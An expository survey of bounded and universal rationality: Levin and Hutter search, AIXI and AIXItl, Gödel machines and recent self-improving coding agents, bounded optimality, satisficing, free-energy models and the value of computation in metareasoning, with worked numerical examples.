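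1. With 10% of the time, list all proofs in some formal system. When a proof shows that a program p always gives the same answer as p\* and never takes more than t(x) steps, add p and its time bound t to a list.
2. With another 10%, calculate t(x) for the bounds on the list, using shares like those in Levin search, and record the smallest value so far.
3. With the remaining 80%, run the program with the smallest value for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Before each run, switch to the best program found so far. Stop when a run finishes.

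The answer is always correct, because the third process runs only p\* and programs with a proof that they agree with it. Hutter shows that for every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c.

The factor 5 comes from the third process. Once the second process has calculated t(x), a run of at most 2 · t(x) steps is enough to finish, and because the runs double in length, all of them together take less than 4 · t(x) steps. The third process gets 80% of the time, so the factor is 4/0.8 = 5.

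The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. The constant d is 40 · 2^(length of p + length of t), and c is about 40 · 2^(length of the proof + 1) times the square of the proof's length. For large enough inputs, 5 · t(x) dominates if t is quick to calculate. If an undiscovered program provably multiplies matrices in k · n² · log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would need about five times as many steps for large n.

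Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are tremendous. A proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, makes c larger than 10³⁰⁰. If no time bound is known that is quick to compute, the algorithm can use the program's own running time as the bound, but then d multiplies the whole running time, as 2ˡ does in Levin search.

Chedid proposes a simpler version and reports that its running time is within a factor O(L²) of t(x), with no added constants, where L is the proof's length. His calculation assumes that the search ends within t(x) steps. But his algorithm cannot write down a proof of L bits until its budget exceeds 2ᴸ, so the exponential overhead remains for all but very large inputs.

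### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that there are functions for which any program can be replaced by one that takes only the logarithm of its running time on all but finitely many inputs. The replacement can be sped up in the same way, so these functions have no fastest program. Such endless speedup is impossible for the problems that Levin search solves, because no program is faster than Levin search by more than a constant factor.

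Hutter's algorithm works for Blum's functions too, so some other program must be far faster than it on almost all inputs. His theorem is still true because it guarantees that the algorithm is the fastest, up to a factor of 5, only among programs that can be proved correct and fast. The faster program therefore cannot be proved both correct and within a time bound that is tight and quick to calculate.

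The algorithm is also only slightly longer than the specification p\*, because its three processes are the same for every problem. A longer program that provably computes the same function can therefore be faster by at most a constant factor, apart from the added terms. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest that provably compute it.

### AIXI

An agent that acts in the world cannot use Levin search to choose its policy. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, points out that measuring the reward a policy earns over a lifetime takes a lifetime, so the agent could test only one policy. It has to predict rewards instead.

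Hutter had proposed a way to do this in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His agent, AIXI, acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. With m as the last cycle it plans for, it chooses

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−l(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q that outputs o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ, and l(q) is the length of q.

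Each program q is a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent, and shorter programs have more weight. If the rewards so far were 1, 0, 1, 0, a program that alternates them has more weight than one that stores those four rewards and then outputs only zeros. Programs that contradict the agent's experience are excluded from the sum. The alternating maxima and sums are the same backward calculation used to solve a finite game against chance, where the agent chooses the best action at each turn.

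AIXI is incomputable because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever produce a given output. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains, an algorithm can approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer. The algorithm eventually settles on the right action, but nobody can tell when it has done so.

The definition also does not help with problems whose only difficulty is computational. In the traveling salesman problem, an agent with a complete map has nothing to learn about the world, and AIXI finds the shortest tour by searching through all possible tours. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes using AIXI here as replacing an NP-complete problem with an incomputable one.

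### AIXItl

One way to make AIXI computable is to consider only hypotheses of at most l bits that run within t steps. The agent then competes only with agents that also plan by trying every sequence of actions. Such agents play chess very badly at any realistic speed.

Hutter's AIXItl instead searches through complete agent programs. In each cycle, a program outputs an action and a rating, an estimate of the total reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl follows the program with the highest rating, but only considers programs with a proof that their rating never exceeds the expected reward that AIXI's weights give them. Without this requirement, a useless program could be chosen by outputting a huge number. The expected reward is incomputable, but an algorithm can approach it from below, so a program can safely output any lower bound it has calculated.

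The agent works as follows:

1. Before acting, go through all strings of a fixed length L and keep those that prove some program's ratings are never too high.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps. If a program does not finish in time, set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, observe the result, and repeat step 3.

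In every cycle, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as the rating of any program within the limits l and t whose ratings have a proof within the limit L. The preparation takes on the order of L² · 2ᴸ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of t · 2ˡ. With l = 100 and t equal to one second of computing, one cycle could take 4 × 10²² years. The preparation usually takes much longer, since a proof about a program is longer than the program.

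The theorem compares programs' ratings, not the rewards they earn. An excellent chess program with no provable estimate of its own success would have no influence on what AIXItl does. Hutter doubts that a very capable program could choose good actions without some way of justifying them, but he accepts that turning the justification into a provable number might take too long.

### Gödel machines

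AIXItl never improves its method of searching for proofs, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher. It starts with an ordinary policy for acting, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. The utility function is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, so time spent on computation counts as a disadvantage if it delays or reduces reward.

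The machine runs a proposed rewrite only after it proves the inequality

u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t).

Here t is slightly in the future, to allow time to check the proof and make the switch. Keeping the present code includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so the inequality would be false if waiting for a better rewrite were worth more. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this alone. It states that when the machine rewrites itself, doing so has higher utility than waiting for any alternative its search might find later.

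Despite its name, the theorem does not imply that the new code is the best possible program, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, since a proof from a false description of the environment could justify a harmful change.

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose Schmidhuber's machine starts with AIXItl as its policy, in an environment where pressing a lever always gives the highest possible reward. A short proof shows that it should interrupt AIXItl's enormous preparation and start pressing. To find such proofs, the machine applies Levin search to programs that write proofs. Since a short program can write a long proof, this search can find long proofs faster than trying all proofs in order of length. The first search still has the usual large constant, but the machine can later rewrite itself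 to reduce it if it can prove that the change is worthwhile.

The proofs become much harder when the code includes a large trained network. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, say that for most changes it is "impossible in practice" to prove a benefit. Their example is a coding agent that gains a new tool for testing programs. The tool may help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the difference. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantee with statistical tests.

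### Replacing proof with testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier agent, which reads records of its performance on a benchmark, proposes a change and edits its own program. The edited version joins an archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

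Comparisons with simpler versions suggest that both self-editing and the archive contributed to the improvement. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad edit made later progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and the system would have rejected both if it had accepted only immediate improvements. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

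Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a better coding score will also be better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, published later in 2025, rates an agent by its descendants instead. Suppose agent A solves 6 tasks out of 10 and its descendants 20 out of 50, while agent B solves 4 out of 10 and its descendants 35 out of 50. A has the higher score, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to edit B, because B and its descendants together solved 65% of their tasks, compared with 43% for A and its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine was 2.4 to 6.9 times faster than its predecessor. It also cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing exactly how well an agent's descendants will do is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate this from a limited number of tests.

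Two systems from 2026 extend this method. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare several of its own runs, or compare its run with another agent's attempt at the same task, before it edits itself. If two failures have a common cause, comparing them narrows down the possible faults. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the programs that grade the agents evolve too. A new grader replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then deletes every score that depended on the old grader.

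| System | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1% on DeepSWE, against 75.0% with a fixed grader |

The figures for the first and third systems come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The systems used different language models, so the table does not rank them. The Red Queen result used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, where the unmodified agent scored 68.8%. At high reasoning effort, the unmodified agent scored 83.0%, so evolving the program raised the score about as much as letting the model reason for longer.

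Small test sets also make it hard to recognise a small improvement. On a set of 60 tasks, an agent with a long-run success rate of 50% will score below 43% or above 57% about a quarter of the time. Picking the highest of many such scores favours lucky agents, so tasks not used in the selection give a fairer measure. Iacob and colleagues report their DeepSWE scores on such tasks. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) adds that a higher score at the end of a run does not show whether any particular edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

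These systems leave much of themselves unchanged. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model and the rule for choosing parents are fixed. A Gödel machine could rewrite both, but only with a proof that the change is useful. Tests can support changes that nobody knows how to prove useful, but a passed test gives only limited evidence about other tasks. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of wider benefit, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score.

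### Levin tree search

Experience can also guide the search itself. In 2018 Laurent Orseau, Levi Lelis, Tor Lattimore and Théophane Weber published Levin tree search, which replaces the share 2⁻ˡ with probabilities from a learned policy. The search explores a tree of positions, such as partial proofs or states of a puzzle. Let π(n) be the product of the policy's probabilities for the steps that lead to position n, and let d(n) be the number of positions on that path, including the start. The algorithm always expands the unexplored position with the smallest value of

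d(n)/π(n).

If n\* is a solution, the algorithm expands at most C = d(n\*)/π(n\*) positions before it finds one. The value d/π can only rise along a path, so every position the algorithm expands has a value of at most C. Each end point of the explored part of the tree therefore has d ≤ C · π. The probabilities of these end points add up to at most 1, so the paths to them contain at most C positions in total.

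For the earlier example of a 20-step proof with 100 options at each step, a policy that treats all options equally gives a bound of 21 × 100²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁴¹ positions. If the policy gives each correct step a probability of 0.5, the bound is about 22 million positions, and if it gives each a probability of 0.9, the bound is 173.

The bound doesn't include the computation needed to train the policy, and it is useless if the policy gives a necessary step a probability near zero. In the 2018 paper's tests on 1,000 generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, its methods were competitive with a leading general-purpose planner. Like Solomonoff's library of routines, a good learned policy gives useful paths a larger share of the search.

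### What a constant factor is worth

With Levin search, the gap between a fast program existing and an agent finding it can close in theory but remain in practice. Suppose brute force solves a problem of size n in 2ⁿ steps, and an unknown 100-bit program solves it in n² steps. Levin search needs at most 2¹⁰⁰ · n² steps, which is less than 2ⁿ only when n is at least 114. At that size both step counts are about 2 × 10³⁴, or more than 10¹⁷ years at a billion steps a second, so Levin search is guaranteed to beat brute force only on problems too large for either to solve in practice.

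The constant also depends on the programming language. A designer can give any chosen program a very short code, so the search tries it almost at once. If the language has short codes for routines that suit the agent's problems, universal search can be practical, and Hutter cites successful applications of Levin search. In those cases, much of the speed comes from what the designer already knew. The theorem provides no method for choosing the language.

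Optimality up to a constant is still useful to theorists. It shows that if P = NP, Levin search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, so a proof of P = NP would not need to supply an algorithm. For a bounded agent, the guarantee is too weak to separate good programs from useless ones. A program that waits 10³⁰ steps before starting has the same order of running time as an otherwise identical one that starts at once. Choosing between them requires a standard such as bounded optimality, which counts every step on the agent's own machine.

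## The best program for a limited machine

We can judge bounded agents by what they decide or by how they decide it. Herbert Simon separated the two standards in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals and circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. The problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets given nutritional requirements has one substantively rational answer, however the shopper finds it. A travelling salesman's shortest tour also exists, and listing every tour would find it, but no computer could finish the list when there are many cities. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

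### Satisficing

Simon had described one such procedure, satisficing, in 1955. A searcher sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. In an example from Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a woman selling a house will accept any price of at least $15,000. If the offers are $13,200, $14,500, $16,000 and $19,000, she sells to the third buyer and never hears from the fourth. If she could compare all four offers, she would take $19,000, but she has to answer each one before the next arrives.

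Suppose she receives one offer on each of four days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and she must sell by the last day. Simon shows that the lowest price she should accept on any day is the price she can expect if she refuses and acts optimally afterwards. Working backwards from the last day gives $15,000 for the third day, $16,250 for the second and about $16,950 for the first. With these prices she gets $17,417 on average. If she satisfices with a fixed level of $15,000 for the first three days, she averages $17,188, about $230 less. If she takes the first offer, she averages $15,000.

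To calculate the best prices, she has to know how likely each offer is on every future day. Simon thought most sellers would instead set a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price without calculating probabilities. More generally, he expected aspiration levels to rise when acceptable options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Lowering the level usually keeps the search from going on forever.

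Satisficing can save a lot of work. In chess, Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he examined fewer than 100 variations in two middle-game positions. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing is usually worse than optimising when the probabilities are known. It can do better than complex strategies when the possible outcomes are unforeseeable or the optimum is too hard to compute.

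### Bounded optimality

Simon's rule leaves open whether a completely different procedure would do better. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore compare all the programs that a given machine can run. They use these definitions:

- An agent function f gives an action for every sequence of percepts (the signals the agent has received so far). The action may be to do nothing.
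- A machine M runs a program l one time step at a time. In each step it takes the latest percept and the program's stored state, and produces an action and a new stored state.
- Agent(l, M) is the agent function that results from running l on M.
- Feasible(M) is the set of agent functions that programs can produce on M.
- V(f, E) is the expected utility of the history that results when an agent with function f acts in environment E.

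A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions:

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E).

A bounded-optimal agent has the best program in L_M, the set of programs that M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E), taken over all l in L_M.

Time spent computing counts against a program, because M can execute only a limited number of instructions per step. While the program is still computing, the agent does nothing or repeats its last action.

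Suppose a computer has five seconds to choose a route for an ambulance. Computing the best route, which is worth 10, takes eight seconds. A rule of thumb takes one second and finds routes worth 8 on average. Missing the deadline is worth 0. A perfectly rational agent would get 10, but on this computer a program that computes the best route gets 0, while the rule of thumb averages 8. If these are the only two programs, the rule of thumb is bounded-optimal. A computer twice as fast would find the best route in four seconds, so the program that computes it would be bounded-optimal there.

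Russell and Subramanian make the same point about tournament chess. A program that searches every line to the end would choose the best move, but it would lose on time. The function "always play the best move within the time limit" is computable but not feasible. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since the number is finite, at least one of them has the best expected results.

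Perfect rationality can be infeasible even when the decision looks small. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers an agent who knows the process that produces a signal, but still has to work out how likely the signal is in each state of the world. For example, an investor may know how a company's accounts turn into its published report. Unless one action is best in every state, no polynomial-time algorithm can always choose the action with the highest expected utility, even if there are only two possible signals. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, which follows from P ≠ NP. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

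### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple mail-sorting machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable moment, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has. If it has no answer, it rejects the letter.

The machine can run several neural networks one after another on the same letter. Suppose a fast network takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Rejected letters count as failures.

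| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |
| Slow network only | 0.5 × 90% = 45% |
| Fast network, then slow network | 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 57% |

The sequence works best because the fast network provides an answer to fall back on. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one best sequence runs the networks in order of increasing accuracy. For any distribution of arrival times, their algorithm uses this fact to find the best sequence of n networks in about n² · L steps, where L is the total running time of all the networks. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the most accurate network that finishes in time.

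They also simulated a sorter with 40 networks, which took 1 to 40 seconds each. All the programs they compared could reject letters. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which the sorter performed best, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The accuracies came from a formula, so real networks could give a different figure. The best sequence is optimal only among sequences of these 40 networks, and some other program for the same machine might beat it.

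### Asymptotic bounded optimality

The best program can change with every small change to the machine, which makes general theorems difficult. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

for every program l′ and every n > n₀. Here n measures the complexity of the environment, such as the number of cities on a map, and V\* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of that complexity. The machine kM is M sped up by a factor k. In other words, a faster machine is all that l needs to do as well as any other program in complex environments.

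The definition speeds up the machine by a factor of k because giving the program k times as long would not help an agent with a deadline. In a problem where only correct answers count and earlier ones are better, meeting this standard means being the fastest algorithm up to a constant factor. As with universal search, the standard is of little use if k is enormous.

When the deadline is unknown, k can be small. Suppose a designer has the best program for each known deadline. She can combine them into one program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Russell and Subramanian show that on a machine four times as fast, the combined program does at least as well as any program on the original machine, no matter when the deadline comes.

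The factor of 4 comes from the doubling, as it does when Levin search works in rounds. If the deadline comes after T seconds, the first program designed for at least T seconds was designed for less than 2T. Running it and all the earlier ones takes less than 4T seconds on the original machine, or less than T on the faster one. (If T is below 1, the unit has to be smaller than a second.)

With the two networks above, the combined program runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the fast network for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the slow network for the 8-second deadline. On the faster machine, it produces the fast network's answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow network's after 2.25 seconds. The sequence designed for this mail sorter produces the same answers after 2 and 7 seconds on the original machine.

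The combined program also needs a rule for when to stop. In the mail sorter, it stops when the next letter arrives. If each second of computation instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, nothing interrupts the program, so Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, which a designer has to calculate in advance. The program stops at the first answer that reaches this level, as in satisficing.

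### The cost of finding the best program

A bounded-optimal program exists, as a best policy does, because the set of candidates is finite. The definition gives no way to find it, and trying 2^(2²⁶) chess programs is far less practical than searching the game of chess.

Finding the best program is sometimes easy, as it was for the ambulance, but it can be at least as hard as solving the original problem. Suppose a salesman will only ever need a tour of one set of fifty cities. The bounded-optimal program for his computer prints the shortest tour from memory. To write this program, someone has to find that tour first. An agent that tried to find its own best program before acting could therefore face a harder problem than an agent that looked for the best action. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, add that this leads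 to an infinite regress, since the agent would also have to decide how long to look for the program.

One reply is that someone else can do the search beforehand. The designer of a mail sorter calculates the best sequence once, and the machine uses it for millions of letters. Evolution can also produce good programs without any animal searching for them, although natural selection favours only programs that do better than their rivals.

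Learning can replace some of the designer's work. Suppose that, for each running time, a learning algorithm produces a network within ε of the best possible and estimates its accuracy to within δ. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with high probability, the sequence of these networks with the highest estimated value is within ε + 2δ of the bounded optimum. The error δ counts twice because the algorithm may overestimate the sequence it chooses and underestimate a better one. For some kinds of network, the number of training examples needed is polynomial. The theorem assumes that new letters resemble those in training, and it gives no limit on the computing time that learning takes.

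These replies work best for decisions that recur often enough to justify the search, so they do not help the salesman with his single tour. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when the set of possible programs is richer than their sequences of networks. The asymptotic standard makes the designer's task easier, since she needs a program of the right general kind rather than the best one. But the doubling construction assumes that she already has good programs for known deadlines.

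### Free energy

Another approach puts a price on computation and leaves out the machine. Ortega and Braun describe an agent by the probability p₀(x) that it would choose option x without thinking and the probability p(x) that it chooses x after thinking. The best p maximises the free energy, an expression from physics:

Σ p(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/p₀(x)).

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far thinking has moved the agent from its initial tendencies, and 1/β is the price per unit. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions: the cost of reaching a result depends only on the result's initial probability, less probable results cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing eight equally likely options down to one therefore costs three times as much as narrowing two down to one. The solution is

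p(x) = p₀(x) · e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, the agent follows its initial tendencies, and as β grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the best option.

Suppose an antelope can flee from a predator in four directions. One is safe and worth 1, and the others are worth 0. All four are equally likely at first. If β = 2, the best compromise is to choose the safe direction 71% of the time. After subtracting the penalty for thinking, this is worth about 0.48, compared with 0.31 for always finding the safe direction and 0.25 for fleeing at random.

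The antelope can choose with exactly the right probabilities without calculating any of this. It picks a direction at random and takes it if it is safe. If the direction is unsafe, the antelope takes it with probability e⁻², or about 14%, and otherwise picks again. This takes about 2.8 picks on average, and would still take about 2.8 with a thousand directions if a quarter of them were safe. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) emphasise in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that random sampling can follow the formula exactly without an exhaustive search.

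Ortega and Braun use random search to avoid the regress. Their agent searches until its resources run out and never reasons about its own limits. Only an outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and effort. In one of their examples, someone draws balls numbered from 1 to 10 from an urn, returning each one, and keeps track of the highest number. High numbers are rare, and each draw costs 0.02. The best plan is to stop after about 35 draws, but an agent that never reasons about costs will stop there only by luck or because someone designed it to. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) identifies the agent's inability to reason about its own limits as a fundamental difference from Russell's work on metareasoning, in which agents estimate the value of each computation.

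The free-energy penalty also has little to do with how hard a computation is. Suppose a prize is behind the left door if a certain formula is satisfiable and behind the right door if it is not. The penalty for moving from an even chance to certainty is (log 2)/β whether the formula has three variables or three million. Ortega and Braun leave to future work how their penalties relate to the time and memory that real algorithms use.

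### Resource-rational analysis

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain how people think using a standard closer to bounded optimality. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher specifies a problem, a set of algorithms the brain might run, and a penalty for the resources each one uses. She finds the algorithm with the highest expected utility after subtracting this penalty, compares its behaviour with people's, and revises her assumptions if the two differ.

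An older experiment that Simon describes shows how such an explanation might work. People see a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and earn a reward for each correct prediction. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time. Almost everyone instead predicts X about 70% of the time and is right only 58% of the time. The only exceptions Simon knew of were well-known game theorists.

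People would get this result if they recalled one earlier symbol at random and predicted it again. Recalling three symbols and predicting the majority would be right 61% of the time. If a correct prediction is worth 1 and each recall subtracts between about 0.017 and 0.08 from the payoff, recalling one symbol is better than recalling more or guessing blindly. Simon instead proposed that people look for patterns in the sequence and try to continue them.

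Critics object that a theorist can fit the costs to almost any behaviour. A lower cost of recall would have explained why people always predicted X, had they done so, and a higher one would have explained coin-tossing. The free-energy formula is even more flexible. With equal initial probabilities, it gives the observed 70% if β is about 2.1. If the theorist can also choose p₀, she can set it equal to the observed frequencies and set β to 0.

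Researchers can answer this objection by changing the penalties for time and errors and predicting how people will respond. In 2018 Lieder and Griffiths, with Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman, tested an explanation of why people's numerical estimates stay too close to their first guess. If people stop adjusting when further thought is no longer worth the time, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high and more when the penalty for errors is high. Two experiments confirmed both predictions. They show that people respond to the penalties in the right direction, but not that people use the best algorithm their brains can run.

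## Deciding what to compute next

Lieder and Griffiths explain people's estimates by supposing that people stop thinking when further thought is no longer worth the time. To follow that rule, an agent has to judge what a computation is worth before doing it. Metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to do, treats each computation as an action that uses resources, and stopping to act on the current best guess as another action. Unlike bounded optimality, which compares whole programs, metareasoning concerns the choices a program makes while it runs.

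### Computations as actions

In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a piece of information is worth to someone who has a decision to make. Two years later James Matheson applied the idea to computations, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good later introduced the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose their computations optimally before they act. From 1988 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald modelled this as a sequence of decisions and used the model to guide a program that played the board game Othello. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, recount this history and turn the model into a Markov decision process:

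- A state is the list of results the agent has computed so far.
- In each state, the agent can do another computation or stop.
- Each computation costs a fixed amount c and adds its result to the list.
- Stopping pays the expected utility of the option that looks best given the results.

A metalevel policy specifies a choice for every such state. Its value is the expected utility of the option the agent finally takes, minus c times the expected number of computations. The Bellman equation describes the best metalevel policy, just as it describes the best policy for acting.

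### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent has to choose between action A, which is worth 10, and action B, which is worth 4 or 14 with equal chance. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the agent takes A and gets 10. If the agent first ran a computation that revealed B's worth, it would take B half the time, when B is worth 14, and A otherwise, for an average of 12. The value of the computation is 12 − 10 = 2, so it is worth doing only if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than 2.

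In general, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent does it and then continues optimally. Its net value is that improvement minus the utility lost by doing this computation and any later ones. An optimal agent stops computing when no computation has a positive net value.

Uncertainty alone does not make a computation valuable. If B were worth either 4 or 9, the agent would be just as unsure of B's value, but it would take A in either case, so computing it would be worth nothing.

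### Looking one step ahead

Calculating the exact value means considering every computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald's approximation, the myopic rule, values each computation as if it were the last:

myopic value = expected utility of the best option after the computation − expected utility of the best option now.

The myopic rule fails when only several computations together can change the decision. Suppose B is worth 14 if two hidden bits agree and 4 if they differ, and computing each bit subtracts 0.5 from the agent's payoff. Knowing one bit gives no information about whether they agree, so B is still worth 9 on average and the agent still takes A. Either bit alone is therefore worth nothing, and an agent following the rule computes neither. Computing both would add 2 to the expected payoff and subtract only 1. The rule would value the second bit at 2 once the first was known,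 but the agent stops before computing the first.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not make her confident enough to leave a city unevacuated, but two or more might.

The myopic rule can stop too early but not too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule does another computation, the optimal policy does too.

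### How long to keep computing

An optimal agent does not compute for long when there is little to gain. Hay and colleagues show that its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the utility subtracted for each computation. In the example with A and B, the value of perfect information is 2, so if c is 0.01, the agent does at most 200 computations on average.

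A single run can still last much longer than the average. In one of their examples, an agent can take a gamble that succeeds half the time, or one whose success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose a success adds 1 to the agent's utility and each simulation of the uncertain gamble subtracts 0.005. The best policy simulates until successes and failures differ by two, then takes the gamble that looks better. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, compared with a bound of about 17. But whenever the counts are equal, they have a 4/9 chance of being equal again two simulations later. About one run in 3,300 therefore lasts more than 20 simulations, and no fixed number is always enough.

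The optimal policy earns 0.532 on average after costs, and the myopic rule earns 0.523. The myopic rule stops after one simulation because no single further result can improve its choice.

There is a fixed limit if the unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the other gamble has a known success rate λ, the optimal policy does at most

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations. For λ = 1/2 and c = 0.001, this is 247. After that many, one more result would move the estimate so little that its myopic value is below its cost, and the same is true in every later state. Hay and colleagues prove that when the myopic rule stops in a state and in all states that could follow it, stopping is optimal. In the example with two bits, the rule would not stop after one bit, so the theorem does not apply.

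### Sampling for reward and sampling for a choice

Monte Carlo tree search is a standard way for programs to play games such as Go. The program simulates many continuations, partly at random, and builds a tree that grows fastest along promising lines. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a rule for choosing what to simulate next. At each position in the tree, it picks the move with the highest

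Q + k · √(2 log N / n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that the program has rarely tried.

The formula comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible in total. Every pull of a bad machine costs her money, so she should soon play mostly the one that looks best. A simulated game, by contrast, takes the same computing time whether the move in it is good or bad. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, point out that avoiding bad moves in simulations can make it slower to learn how good those moves are. If one move is clearly ahead, another simulation of it is unlikely to change the decision, while a few simulations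 of a rival might. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, because their designers assumed that the gambler would play forever.

In a standard bandit problem with independent machines and discounted winnings, the optimal strategy is to score each machine using only its own results and play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that this does not work for choosing computations. Suppose option P is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option Q is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with each value equally likely, and the agent can reveal either option's value for 0.2. If there is a safe option worth 0, the agent should reveal P first. Q looks best initially, and the agent would still take it if it learned only that Q is worth 0.25. If the safe option is worth 1, the agent should reveal Q first, because it would now switch to the safe option if Q were worth 0.25.

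Hay and colleagues compared several rules on problems with 25 options with random success rates. Their "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time, clearly outperformed all the others across a wide range of penalties per simulation. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached states where no single result could change its choice. With fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 simulations, the bandit rule used in UCT always did considerably worse than rules based on the value of information.

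They also modified Pachi, a strong Go program, and had it play on a 9×9 board against a version that used UCT throughout. The modified program estimated the value of information for simulations of its next move and used UCT deeper in the tree. It stopped simulating when the estimated value of any further simulation fell below a small fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games. Its advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations. The program both chose simulations better and used its time better, and the 64% does not show how much each contributed.

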